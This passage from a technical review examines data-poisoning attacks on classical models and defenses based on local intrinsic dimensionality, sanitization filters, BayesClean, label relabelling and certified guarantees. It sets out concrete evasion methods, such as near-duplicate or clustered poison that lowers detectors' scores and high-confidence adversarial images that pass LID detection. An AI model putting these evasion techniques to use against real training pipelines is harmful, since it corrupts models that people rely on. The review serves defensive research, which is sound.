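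Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a different penalty in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. Their attacker maximizes α times the model's error minus (1 − α) times a measure of how detectable the poison is. In an artificial example, the poisoned points were far from the clean data at α = 1 but jumped into it at α = 0.6, because the penalty dominated the objective. When they divided the error and the detectability measure each by its own reference value, the points moved gradually toward the clean data as α fell, so the attacker could choose a useful compromise. Weerasinghe and colleagues don't mention any such rescaling.

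The starting positions may have made matters worse. Each poisoned point begins as a copy of a clean point, and its LID stays low while it is close to the original. In the earlier example with k = 20, where the LID would be 6 without the original, the estimate is zero before the copy moves. It rises to about 2.0 when the copy has moved 0.1% of the distance to its farthest neighbour, and to 3.7 at 10%. A penalty on LID therefore pulls each poisoned point back towards its starting position, where it duplicates a clean point and does little harm.

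On this account, the attacker failed because the search lowered LID too well, whereas Weerasinghe and colleagues hold that it could not lower LID properly. The final LID values of the poisoned points would help to settle the question, but they don't report them. (If they estimated LID within random samples of the data, the original would often be missing from the sample and the pull would be weaker.)

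One simple check doesn't require those values. An attacker who chooses *a* can set it to zero, which gives the standard attack, so the best adaptive attack must do at least as much damage to a model protected by BIG-LID as the standard attack does. If the standard attack raises that model's error by more than 1%, the adaptive search missed a better solution at *a* = 0.

The penalty also pushes LID lower than the attacker needs. BIG-LID flags the points in the higher of two Gaussians, so poisoned points only need LID values similar to those of the clean influential points. The sum in the objective keeps rewarding lower LID beyond that level, which reduces the damage the attack does. A better penalty would drop to zero once a point's LID reached a normal value. Weerasinghe and colleagues tried neither this nor a search without gradients, such as testing many random placements and keeping the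 best.

### The earlier result on altered images

Athalye and colleagues studied test-time attacks, in which someone slightly alters an image so that a trained network misclassifies it. Ma and colleagues had proposed detecting such images by their LID. They measured each image's LID at every layer of the network, using a batch of clean images as neighbours, and trained a classifier on these values to tell altered images from normal and randomly noisy ones.

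Ma and colleagues then attacked this detector themselves, adding an LID penalty to the attacker's objective and searching for the best penalty weight between 0.001 and 1,000,000. The attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images when the detector used a single layer, and on every image when it used all the layers. They concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective did not make detection harder. Their search over weights was much more thorough than anything described for BIG-LID.

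Athalye and colleagues agreed that the gradient search had failed but drew the opposite conclusion. The attack could change an image by any amount, which always makes it possible to fool a classifier, so a success rate below 100% meant that the search had become stuck. They listed this as one of several warning signs that a defense only hinders gradient search. Another is that random sampling finds attacks that gradient search misses.

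They got past the detector without using LID at all. They made high-confidence examples, which means that they kept altering each image until the network strongly preferred the wrong class, instead of stopping as soon as it changed its answer. On CIFAR-10, these images cut the network's accuracy to 2%, although no pixel value changed by more than 1.5% of its range. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, almost the same as the 98% of unaltered images that it passed. Athalye and colleagues conclude that LID "is not adequate as a defense", and question whether high LID is a basic property of altered images or a by-product of certain attacks. (Ma and colleagues had told them that they did not intend LID as a defense.)

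Weerasinghe and colleagues cite Athalye and colleagues' finding that gradient search fails on LID, but not their finding that an attacker with no knowledge of the detector could easily get past it.

The detector might have failed because Ma and colleagues had trained it only on low-confidence examples. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested this by training a new detector for each attack and confidence level, which favours the defender. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Ma and colleagues had also used, and EAD, a related attack that tends to concentrate its changes in fewer pixels. These are the shares of altered CIFAR-10 images that the detectors caught:

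| Confidence setting | Carlini-Wagner | EAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 46.9% |
| 40 | 40.4% | 41.3% |

Training one detector on all the confidence levels together didn't help. It caught fewer than 45% of the altered images at every level, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

Lu and colleagues also tested the detector on images made to fool a different network. On MNIST, the network under attack classified fewer than 2% of the highest-confidence EAD images correctly, and the detector caught about 31% of these images. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught about 23%, but the low rate matters less there because the network still classified most of the images correctly.

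These experiments altered test images, so they don't show that BIG-LID would fail against poisoning. A poisoner has to change the trained model, which may require larger and more noticeable changes to the data. But a poisoner also has the advantage of supplying some of the neighbours that images are measured against, whereas Ma and colleagues used only clean neighbours that the attacker could not touch.

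### Adding a near-duplicate

Take point B from the first section, whose four nearest neighbours are at distances 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4. An attacker adds a second poisoned point 0.01 away. With k still at 4, the new point pushes the farthest neighbour off the list:

| Neighbour | Before: distance | Before: ln(r_i/r_max) | After: distance | After: ln(r_i/r_max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | −0.288 | 0.01 | −5.940 |
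| 2nd | 3.5 | −0.134 | 3 | −0.236 |
| 3rd | 3.8 | −0.051 | 3.5 | −0.082 |
| 4th | 4 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Mean | | −0.118 | | −1.565 |
| LID estimate | | about 8.5 | | about 0.6 |

B is as far from the clean data as before, but its LID estimate has fallen by more than 90% because the logarithm of a very small ratio is a large negative number, which dominates the mean. The new point has almost the same neighbours as B, so its LID is also about 0.6.

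The bounds that Weerasinghe and colleagues derived in 2021 for a moved point's LID allow for a poisoner who keeps it low. Both bounds contain the factor ln[F_b(y)/F_b(δx)], which compares the share of data within a larger and a smaller distance of the moved point. If 50 of 1,000 points lie within the larger distance and one lies within the smaller, the factor is ln 50, or about 3.9. If the attacker then adds ten poisoned points within the smaller distance, the counts become 60 and 11, and the factor drops to 1.7. Moving an image farther raised the bounds in their experiments, but they moved images individually and did not surround them with other poisoned points.

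An attacker could use near-duplicates against BIG-LID without computing any gradient of LID. Instead of starting from 90 clean points, the attacker could start from 45 and duplicate each one. Under the standard attack, the two copies have identical gradients, so they move together. At the end, the attacker separates them slightly. Two points in the same place influence a ridge model exactly as much as one point with double weight, so the attacker loses only the freedom to place 90 points independently. This loss may be small, since Jagielski and colleagues found that the best poison points for linear regression gather near the corners of the feature range.

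If the pairs ended up with lower LID than the influential clean points, BIG-LID would make things worse. The higher-LID Gaussian would consist of clean points, and the defender would reduce their weight while leaving the poison at full weight. Picking the best candidate model would only partly limit the harm, because the undefended model is not among the candidates. Nobody appears to have tried this attack, so its effect is unknown.

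### Possible countermeasures

A defender could flag very low values as well as high ones. An LID of 0.6 would then look as suspicious as one of 8.5. But the attacker can choose the distance between the two poisoned points, and so can aim for an ordinary value. Suppose k is 20, the farthest neighbour is 4 units away and the poisoned point's LID is 8.5. If one added point replaces a neighbour and the other 19 keep the same average log-ratio, the results are:

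| Distance to the added point | LID estimate |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.4 |

An attacker who knows that clean points usually have an LID of about 4 would choose a distance of 0.25. The same method works against the linear regression defense, which compares each point's LID with its neighbours' average and treats points far below that average as suspect. A near-duplicate at a distance of 0.01 would look suspicious, but a poisoned point at a suitable distance could have an LID close to its neighbours' average. Flagging both unusually low and unusually high LIDs would also catch more clean points, including genuine repeated measurements.

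Removing duplicates before computing LID is a better response. It would catch the pair 0.01 apart, and merging the two points into one would also halve their influence on the model. To avoid this, the attacker can use several more distant companions. In the same example, five companions at a distance of 2 lower the LID to about 3.8. With at least five features, six poisoned points can all lie 2 units from one another, so each serves as a companion to the others. The nearest clean neighbours are about 3 units away, so a rule that treats points 2 units apart as duplicates would probably remove a lot of clean data elsewhere.

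Increasing k dilutes the effect of each near-duplicate. One at a distance of 0.01 lowers an LID of 8.5 to 2.4 when k is 20, but only to 5.7 when k is 100. The attacker then needs five near-duplicates to reach 2.4 again, because the effect depends on the share of the k neighbours that are close. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore disguise fewer separate groups. But a larger k also makes the neighbourhood less local. In the CLIP experiments, it improved results for the plain distance to the k-th neighbour, which a few close neighbours cannot shorten. It did not improve results for LID.

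Random batches make it harder to hide poisoned points in pairs. K-LID-SVM, the defense for support vector machines, measures LID within random batches of 100 points. With 500 training points, if a poisoned point has only one near-duplicate, the two land in the same batch about one time in five. The attacker would need about ten near-duplicates for a 90% chance that at least one shares the point's batch. At a poison rate of 10%, the attacker controls 50 points, enough for four groups of eleven. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that adding more poison can take little extra effort when the data come from sensors, because devices from the same supplier often share a vulnerability.

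### Attacks on K-LID-SVM

The kernel distance in K-LID-SVM gives no protection against near-duplicates. With γ = 0.01, the near-duplicate at distance 0.01 lowers point B's K-LID from about 4.0 to 0.3, nearly the same proportional drop as for plain LID. If the near-duplicate has the same label as B, it lowers the in-class value but doesn't change the out-class value, so the cross-class ratio falls too. If the defender's fitted weight curve falls as K-LID rises, B then gets close to full weight.

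This trick requires the attacker to add points or change features. An attacker who can only flip labels has to find clean points that already lie close together and flip their labels as a group, as in the earlier example where two adjacent flips hid each other.

Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that a further study could build K-LID into attack algorithms and measure how much damage an attacker must give up to avoid detection. No such study appears to have followed. In the closest later work, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe BIG-LID and reuse two of its datasets, Heart Disease and Appliances, but test their stealthy attack against other defenses. Their attack's penalty depends on how far a poisoned point's response lies from the clean model's prediction, not on LID, so poison with a low penalty could still have unusual features and a high LID.

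## Attacks on similar defenses, and defenses with guarantees

Researchers have tested some filters related to the LID defenses more thoroughly and broken several of them. These filters look for points that lie far from other training points or that a model fits badly. A few other defenses have proven guarantees, but each guarantee holds only for a limited amount of poison or a particular kind of data.

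### Clustered poison against five filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked a linear SVM whose defender first discards the most suspicious 5% of each class. They tried five ways of scoring suspicion:

- The L2 filter measures a point's distance from the average of its class.
- The slab filter measures that distance only along the line joining the two class averages.
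- The loss filter uses the point's loss under a model trained on all the data.
- The SVD filter measures how far the point lies outside the few directions that account for most of the data.
- The k-NN filter uses the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker knows the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, and can add at most 3% poisoned points. An attack counts as successful only if it does serious damage no matter which filter the defender uses.

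The k-NN filter is the easiest to get past. If the attacker puts six or more poisoned points in almost the same place, each has its fifth-nearest neighbour close by. Clustering also helps against the SVD and loss filters, because a concentrated group has more influence on the directions or model that the filter fits to the data. It does not help against the L2 and slab filters, since 3% of the data can hardly move a class average. The attacker therefore treats those two filters' limits as constraints and searches for the most harmful positions within them.

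Clustering the poisoned points barely weakens this attack. In a linear SVM, every poisoned point that violates the margin shifts the weights in proportion to its label times its features. Ten such points with the same label therefore have the same effect as ten copies of their average. The average also violates the margin, because the score is linear, and it passes the filter if the permitted region is convex. Koh and colleagues prove that, for a fixed convex region, any SVM an attacker can produce with many poisoned points can also be produced with poisoned points at one location per class.

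In their fastest attack, the attacker first trains a "decoy" model on the clean data plus mislabelled test points. The attacker then places poisoned points at two locations, chosen so that their gradient cancels the clean data's gradient at the decoy's weights. Training on the poisoned data then ends at or near the decoy. The attacker can also require the poisoned points to have a low loss under the decoy, so that they pass the loss filter. On Enron, a set of spam and legitimate emails, this attack took 27 seconds to reach a 17% error rate, while an attack that followed the gradient of the test loss took 286 minutes.

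These are the SVM's error rates on clean data and under the most damaging attack tested on each dataset, with 3% poison:

| Dataset | Clean data | Poisoned and filtered |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s against 7s | 0.7% | little change |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1.3% | about 8% |
| Enron emails | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9% | 29.2% |

Koh and colleagues suspect that the two text datasets are more vulnerable because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate. They found that the attack would have been just as effective without the k-NN and SVD filters. They also tried adding test examples with flipped labels, which did much less damage, so their results mainly show the danger of attackers who control features.

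### Which steps carry over to local dimension

LID uses the same neighbour distances as the k-NN filter but ignores their scale, so a tight cluster does not automatically evade an LID-based defense. If the attacker puts more than k poisoned points into a tiny cluster, the k nearest neighbours of each point are all poisoned, and the point's LID depends only on the cluster's shape. Points scattered evenly through m dimensions have an LID of about m, however small the cluster is. If the poisoned points were copies of one point, disguised with random noise in hundreds of features, they could have a very high LID, and a defense that treats high values as suspicious might catch a cluster that the k-NN filter missed.

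An attacker who knows this can add the noise in fewer directions. If clean points have an LID of about 6, noise spread over six directions gives the poisoned points about the same value. This method is more flexible than the near-duplicates in the previous section, but it requires more poisoned points in one place. Nobody seems to have tested it.

A filter based only on LID also doesn't limit how far poisoned points can lie from the clean data. Koh and colleagues call the L2 filter essential because it sets such a limit, without which an attacker can change the SVM arbitrarily. The cluster with noise in six directions has the same LID whether it is one unit or a thousand units from the clean data. A defender can fix this by restricting every feature to a plausible range.

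The two-location theorem carries over less well. K-LID-SVM uses a radial kernel, so the points would have to be averaged in the transformed space, where their average generally doesn't correspond to any real example. The theorem doesn't cover ridge regression either, because a point's contribution to the gradient is its prediction error times its features. The error itself depends on the features, so copies of the average don't have the same effect as the original points.

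A defender can look for clusters of poisoned points directly. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack that blends real examples of one class and labels the results as the other class. The blends cluster near the class average. One of their defenses reverses the k-NN filter by flagging points whose average distance to their neighbours is unusually small. It identified every poisoned point on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with no false alarms. But they designed it for this one attack, and an attacker who knew about it could spread the points out until their distances looked ordinary.

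### Poison near the regression line

The attacker in the study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues uses a number α to balance the model's error against R, a measure of how detectable the poison is. The attacker tries only to increase the error when α = 1, and mainly to avoid detection when α = 0.1.

R is the product of two losses. The attacker takes a regression model trained on clean data, shifts its predictions up by σ for one loss and down by σ for the other, and measures how badly each shifted model fits the poison. Here σ is the typical size of the clean model's errors. For a single poisoned point whose response is e away from the clean prediction, this works out to

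R = ¼(e² − σ²)².

R is zero at e = σ, 2.25σ⁴ at e = 2σ and 16σ⁴ at e = 3σ, so the attacker gains most by placing responses about σ away from the clean line. If the errors are normally distributed, nearly a third of the clean points lie farther from the line than σ, and a filter that removes points with large errors would remove many of these clean points before the poisoned ones.

They tested the attack on data about loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use, with poison rates from 0% to 45%. They attacked linear regression on all four datasets and small neural networks on the first two. The defenses were Huber regression, SEVER and TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors. Against the unrestrained attack, some defenses helped only when the poison rate was below about 15%. Against the stealthiest attack, most defenses gave a higher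 error than no defense. The neural networks were generally harder to protect.

Part of this failure comes from the settings. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues configured the defenses that need a preset rejection count to discard 40% of the training data, whatever the true poison rate. At a poison rate of 5%, the clean points that such a defense discards make up at least 35% of the training data. The stealthiest attacks also do less damage to an undefended model, so discarding clean data can easily do more harm than removing the poison does good. An artificial example avoids the problem of a wrong rejection count by giving TRIM the correct number of poisoned points. TRIM removed them at a poison rate of 20% but began to miss some at around 24%, because the poison had pulled the regression line so far that the clean points no longer had smaller errors than the poisoned ones.

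None of these tests included BIG-LID, and the attacker did not know which defense was in use, so the results are only indirect evidence about defenses based on local dimension. A defense that examines features might work well against this attack. A point's influence on a regression slope grows with both its error and how extreme its features are, so an attacker who keeps the errors small has a reason to make the features extreme, which might give the points an unusual LID. It would take an experiment to tell whether BIG-LID would do better than TRIM here or fail because the poisoned points gather at the same extremes and lower each other's LID.

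### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defense, BayesClean, that does not need an estimate of the poison rate. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each point a predicted response μ and a standard deviation s. The variance s² has two parts:

s² = (estimated noise in the data) + (uncertainty about the weights at this point).

Poison that conflicts with the clean data raises the noise estimate, so s grows with the poison rate. BayesClean accepts points within 0.5s of the prediction, flags those between 0.5s and 1.5s for inspection, and rejects the rest. (The printed formula compares the size of y with the size of μ + 0.5s, which does not describe an interval around μ, but the explanation makes the intention clear.)

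In the experiments, BayesClean also rejected the flagged points. If the responses were normally distributed with standard deviation s, this would leave only 38% of the data. Linear regression can often still work with that much data removed. BayesClean was competitive at low poison rates and beat most of the other defenses once the rate passed 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI also did well on most datasets, but it was given a set of trusted examples.

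The comparison may make BayesClean look better than it is, because R is lowest for responses one typical error from the clean line, and BayesClean rejects everything beyond half a standard deviation. The two distances are not directly comparable, since the poison changes both μ and s. But an attacker who knew the rule could aim for smaller errors, and the paper reports no such attack.

### Relabelling by majority vote

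*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a defense that relabels training points based on their neighbours. It finds each point's k nearest neighbours and their most common label. If the fraction of neighbours with that label is at least η, the point receives it. Otherwise, the point keeps its own label.

They tested relabelling on breast-cancer diagnoses, MNIST 1s and 7s, and spam. The attacker flipped labels one at a time, each time choosing the flip that most increased a linear classifier's loss on held-out data. With 20% of the labels flipped and no defense, the error was 2.8 times its clean value (the error with no attack or defense) on the cancer data, 6.0 times on MNIST and 4.5 times on spam. After relabelling, the error was close to the clean value on the cancer and spam data and slightly above it on MNIST. Relabelling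 slightly increased the error when there was no attack.

Paudice and colleagues used η = 0.5 in most of their experiments. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half the votes, so this setting replaces every label with the result of the vote. The classifier then learns to imitate a nearest-neighbour classifier. They also chose k with a trusted validation set of 100 points, as many as in the training set, and a defender with that much clean data could train on it directly.

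Voting can succeed where cross-class LID, the ratio of same-class to other-class LID, fails. In the earlier example of points on a line, one class lies at 0 to 6 and the other at 10 to 16, and flipping the points at 0 and 1 made the clean point at 2 look the most suspicious of the three. With k = 5, a majority vote corrects both flips and changes no other labels. To defeat the vote, the attacker has to flip most of the labels among a point's neighbors. If the attacker flips the points at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the vote fails to correct the first three and mislabels the clean point at 4. Paudice and colleagues leave coordinated flips like these, and attackers who try to avoid detection, to future work.

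### When density-based filtering provably works

Given n points and a number z, the ideal defense for an SVM would discard z points so that the rest have the widest possible margin. *Defending SVMs against poisoning attacks* proves that this problem is NP-complete, even in a simplified version with one class and no slack.

The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into an SVM problem. In 3-SAT, the solver assigns true or false to each variable so that every three-part clause contains at least one true part. The SVM version has two opposite points for each variable, one meaning "true" and the other "false", and keeping one of them sets the variable's value. Each clause also has a point, placed so that a wide margin is possible only if the chosen values satisfy that clause. A fast method that always found the widest margin would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

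Unless P = NP, the result also rules out a fully polynomial approximation scheme, which would get as close to the best margin as the user wants in time that grows only moderately with the precision. The proof doesn't support the paper's further claim that no fixed level of approximation is achievable in polynomial time. The gap it creates between solvable and unsolvable puzzles shrinks as the number of variables grows, so a fast method that always reaches, for example, 90% of the best margin could still exist. Worst-case hardness also doesn't imply that ordinary datasets are difficult.

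The paper then discusses DBSCAN, a clustering method that CURIE, an earlier SVM defense, also used. DBSCAN treats a point as part of a dense region if enough other points lie within a distance r of it, and links nearby dense points into clusters. The defender runs it on each class and keeps only the largest cluster in each. This removes tightly clustered poison, which forms a small cluster of its own.

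The main theorem is that the largest cluster is exactly the clean data when the clean points come from one connected region with a smooth boundary, every poisoned point lies more than some distance δ from that region, and there are enough clean points. The number needed depends on the data's doubling dimension ρ, the smallest number for which 2^ρ balls of radius r always cover the part of the data inside a ball of radius 2r. Covering a region of diameter Δ takes roughly (Δ/δ)^ρ balls of radius δ, and each must contain several clean points or the clean data could split into separate clusters. If Δ is ten times δ, this takes about 100 balls when ρ is 2 and a million when ρ is 6.

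The full requirement contains another term that grows even faster, but according to the paper, the bound is probably far too cautious because it requires removing every poisoned point. The bound still helps explain why low intrinsic dimension helps a defender. The number of original features does not appear in it, so images with hundreds of pixels require no more data than simpler examples with the same doubling dimension.

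Unlike the defenses in the earlier sections, the theorem uses one number for the whole dataset, its doubling dimension, to indicate how much clean data a density filter needs. Doubling dimension is related to LID, but the theorem does not show that poisoned points have an unusual LID. Its assumption about distance also excludes poison hidden among the clean points, and an attacker could violate the assumption by adding a trail of points that links a poisoned cluster to the clean one.

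In the experiments, DBSCAN detected poison much better than the k-NN filter, as measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of poison found with the share of removals that were correct. On a mushroom dataset attacked with one of Koh and colleagues' methods, DBSCAN's score rose from 0.72 at a 4% poison rate to 0.87 at 10%. The k-NN filter's score never exceeded 0.17. But the defender chose r to discard exactly as many points as were poisoned, and a real defender would have to guess that number.

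### Certificates

A certified defense comes with a limit on the damage that any attack within stated bounds can do, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang derived such a limit in 2017 for the L2 and slab filters. Let ε be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. Ignoring the penalty on large weights, the trained model's average loss on clean training data is at most

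min over θ of [clean loss(θ) + ε × largest loss(θ) of any permitted point].

Training minimizes the total loss on clean and poisoned points, so the trained model's total loss is no higher than that of any other model θ. The loss on the poisoned points cannot be negative, so the trained model's clean loss is also no higher than θ's total loss. The defender can compute the limit because the expression in brackets no longer depends on which points the attacker chose.

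Koh and colleagues report that the limit was low enough to protect the MNIST digits and, to a lesser extent, the dog and fish photographs at low poison rates. It could not certify the email and film-review models, which they later attacked successfully. The limit also holds only if poison cannot change which points the filter permits. At a poison rate of 30%, an attacker could move the class averages and raise the error on the MNIST digits by 39 percentage points. This condition would be much harder to meet for LID, since a single added neighbour can change a point's score from suspicious to normal.

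Randomized smoothing gives a certificate against label flips. The defender trains many models, each on a copy of the data in which every label has been flipped at random with probability q, and predicts the class that most of the models choose. Suppose there are two classes and a fraction p of all such models would choose the winner. Changing one label in the original data makes any particular noisy copy at most (1 − q)/q times as likely. After r changes, the losing class therefore has a share of at most

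(1 − p) × ((1 − q)/q)^r.

The prediction cannot change while this is below one half. With p = 0.99, the formula guarantees the prediction against one flip when q = 0.1 and against nine when q = 0.4. A sharper calculation raises the guarantee at q = 0.4 to about 30 flips. More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same p, but it also makes the models less accurate and less likely to agree. Even if all the models agree, the defender needs 299 of them to be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99. A classifier based on ridge regression doesn't need many models, because its score is a weighted sum of the training labels and standard probability bounds apply to it directly.

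Training with differential privacy similarly protects against poisoning by limiting how much any one example can affect the model. Goldblum and colleagues note that it can also help attackers in federated learning, where the added noise may hide their updates from the server.

In partitioned training, the defender divides the data into groups, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. A fixed rule assigns each point to a group by its features alone, so a flipped label affects only one model. One changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two, so the prediction can't change if the number of flips is less than half the lead. For example, suppose a defender divides 50,000 images into 250 groups and the vote is 180 to 40, with the remaining 30 votes spread over other classes. The lead is 140, so 69 flips can't change the result, whichever labels the attacker chooses.

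The total training compute is modest because the defender uses each image only once, but each model learns from 200 images and is likely to be less accurate. Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed against only 124 label flips, or 0.25% of the data. The FLIP backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 changed 1,500 labels. To guarantee a prediction against that many, the defender would need more than 3,000 groups, with fewer than 17 images in each.

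Nearest-neighbour classifiers have a built-in guarantee of the same kind. If 9 of a point's 10 neighbours vote for one class, an attacker must flip at least 4 of them to produce a tie. The same count applies to each label that Paudice and colleagues' method assigns, but not to the classifier they train afterwards. On the attack side, *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) presents a method for choosing label flips against these classifiers, with a proof of how close it comes to the best possible attack.

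All three voting methods guarantee only that a prediction is the same as it would have been without the attack, so a certified prediction is still wrong if the classifier would have been wrong on clean data.
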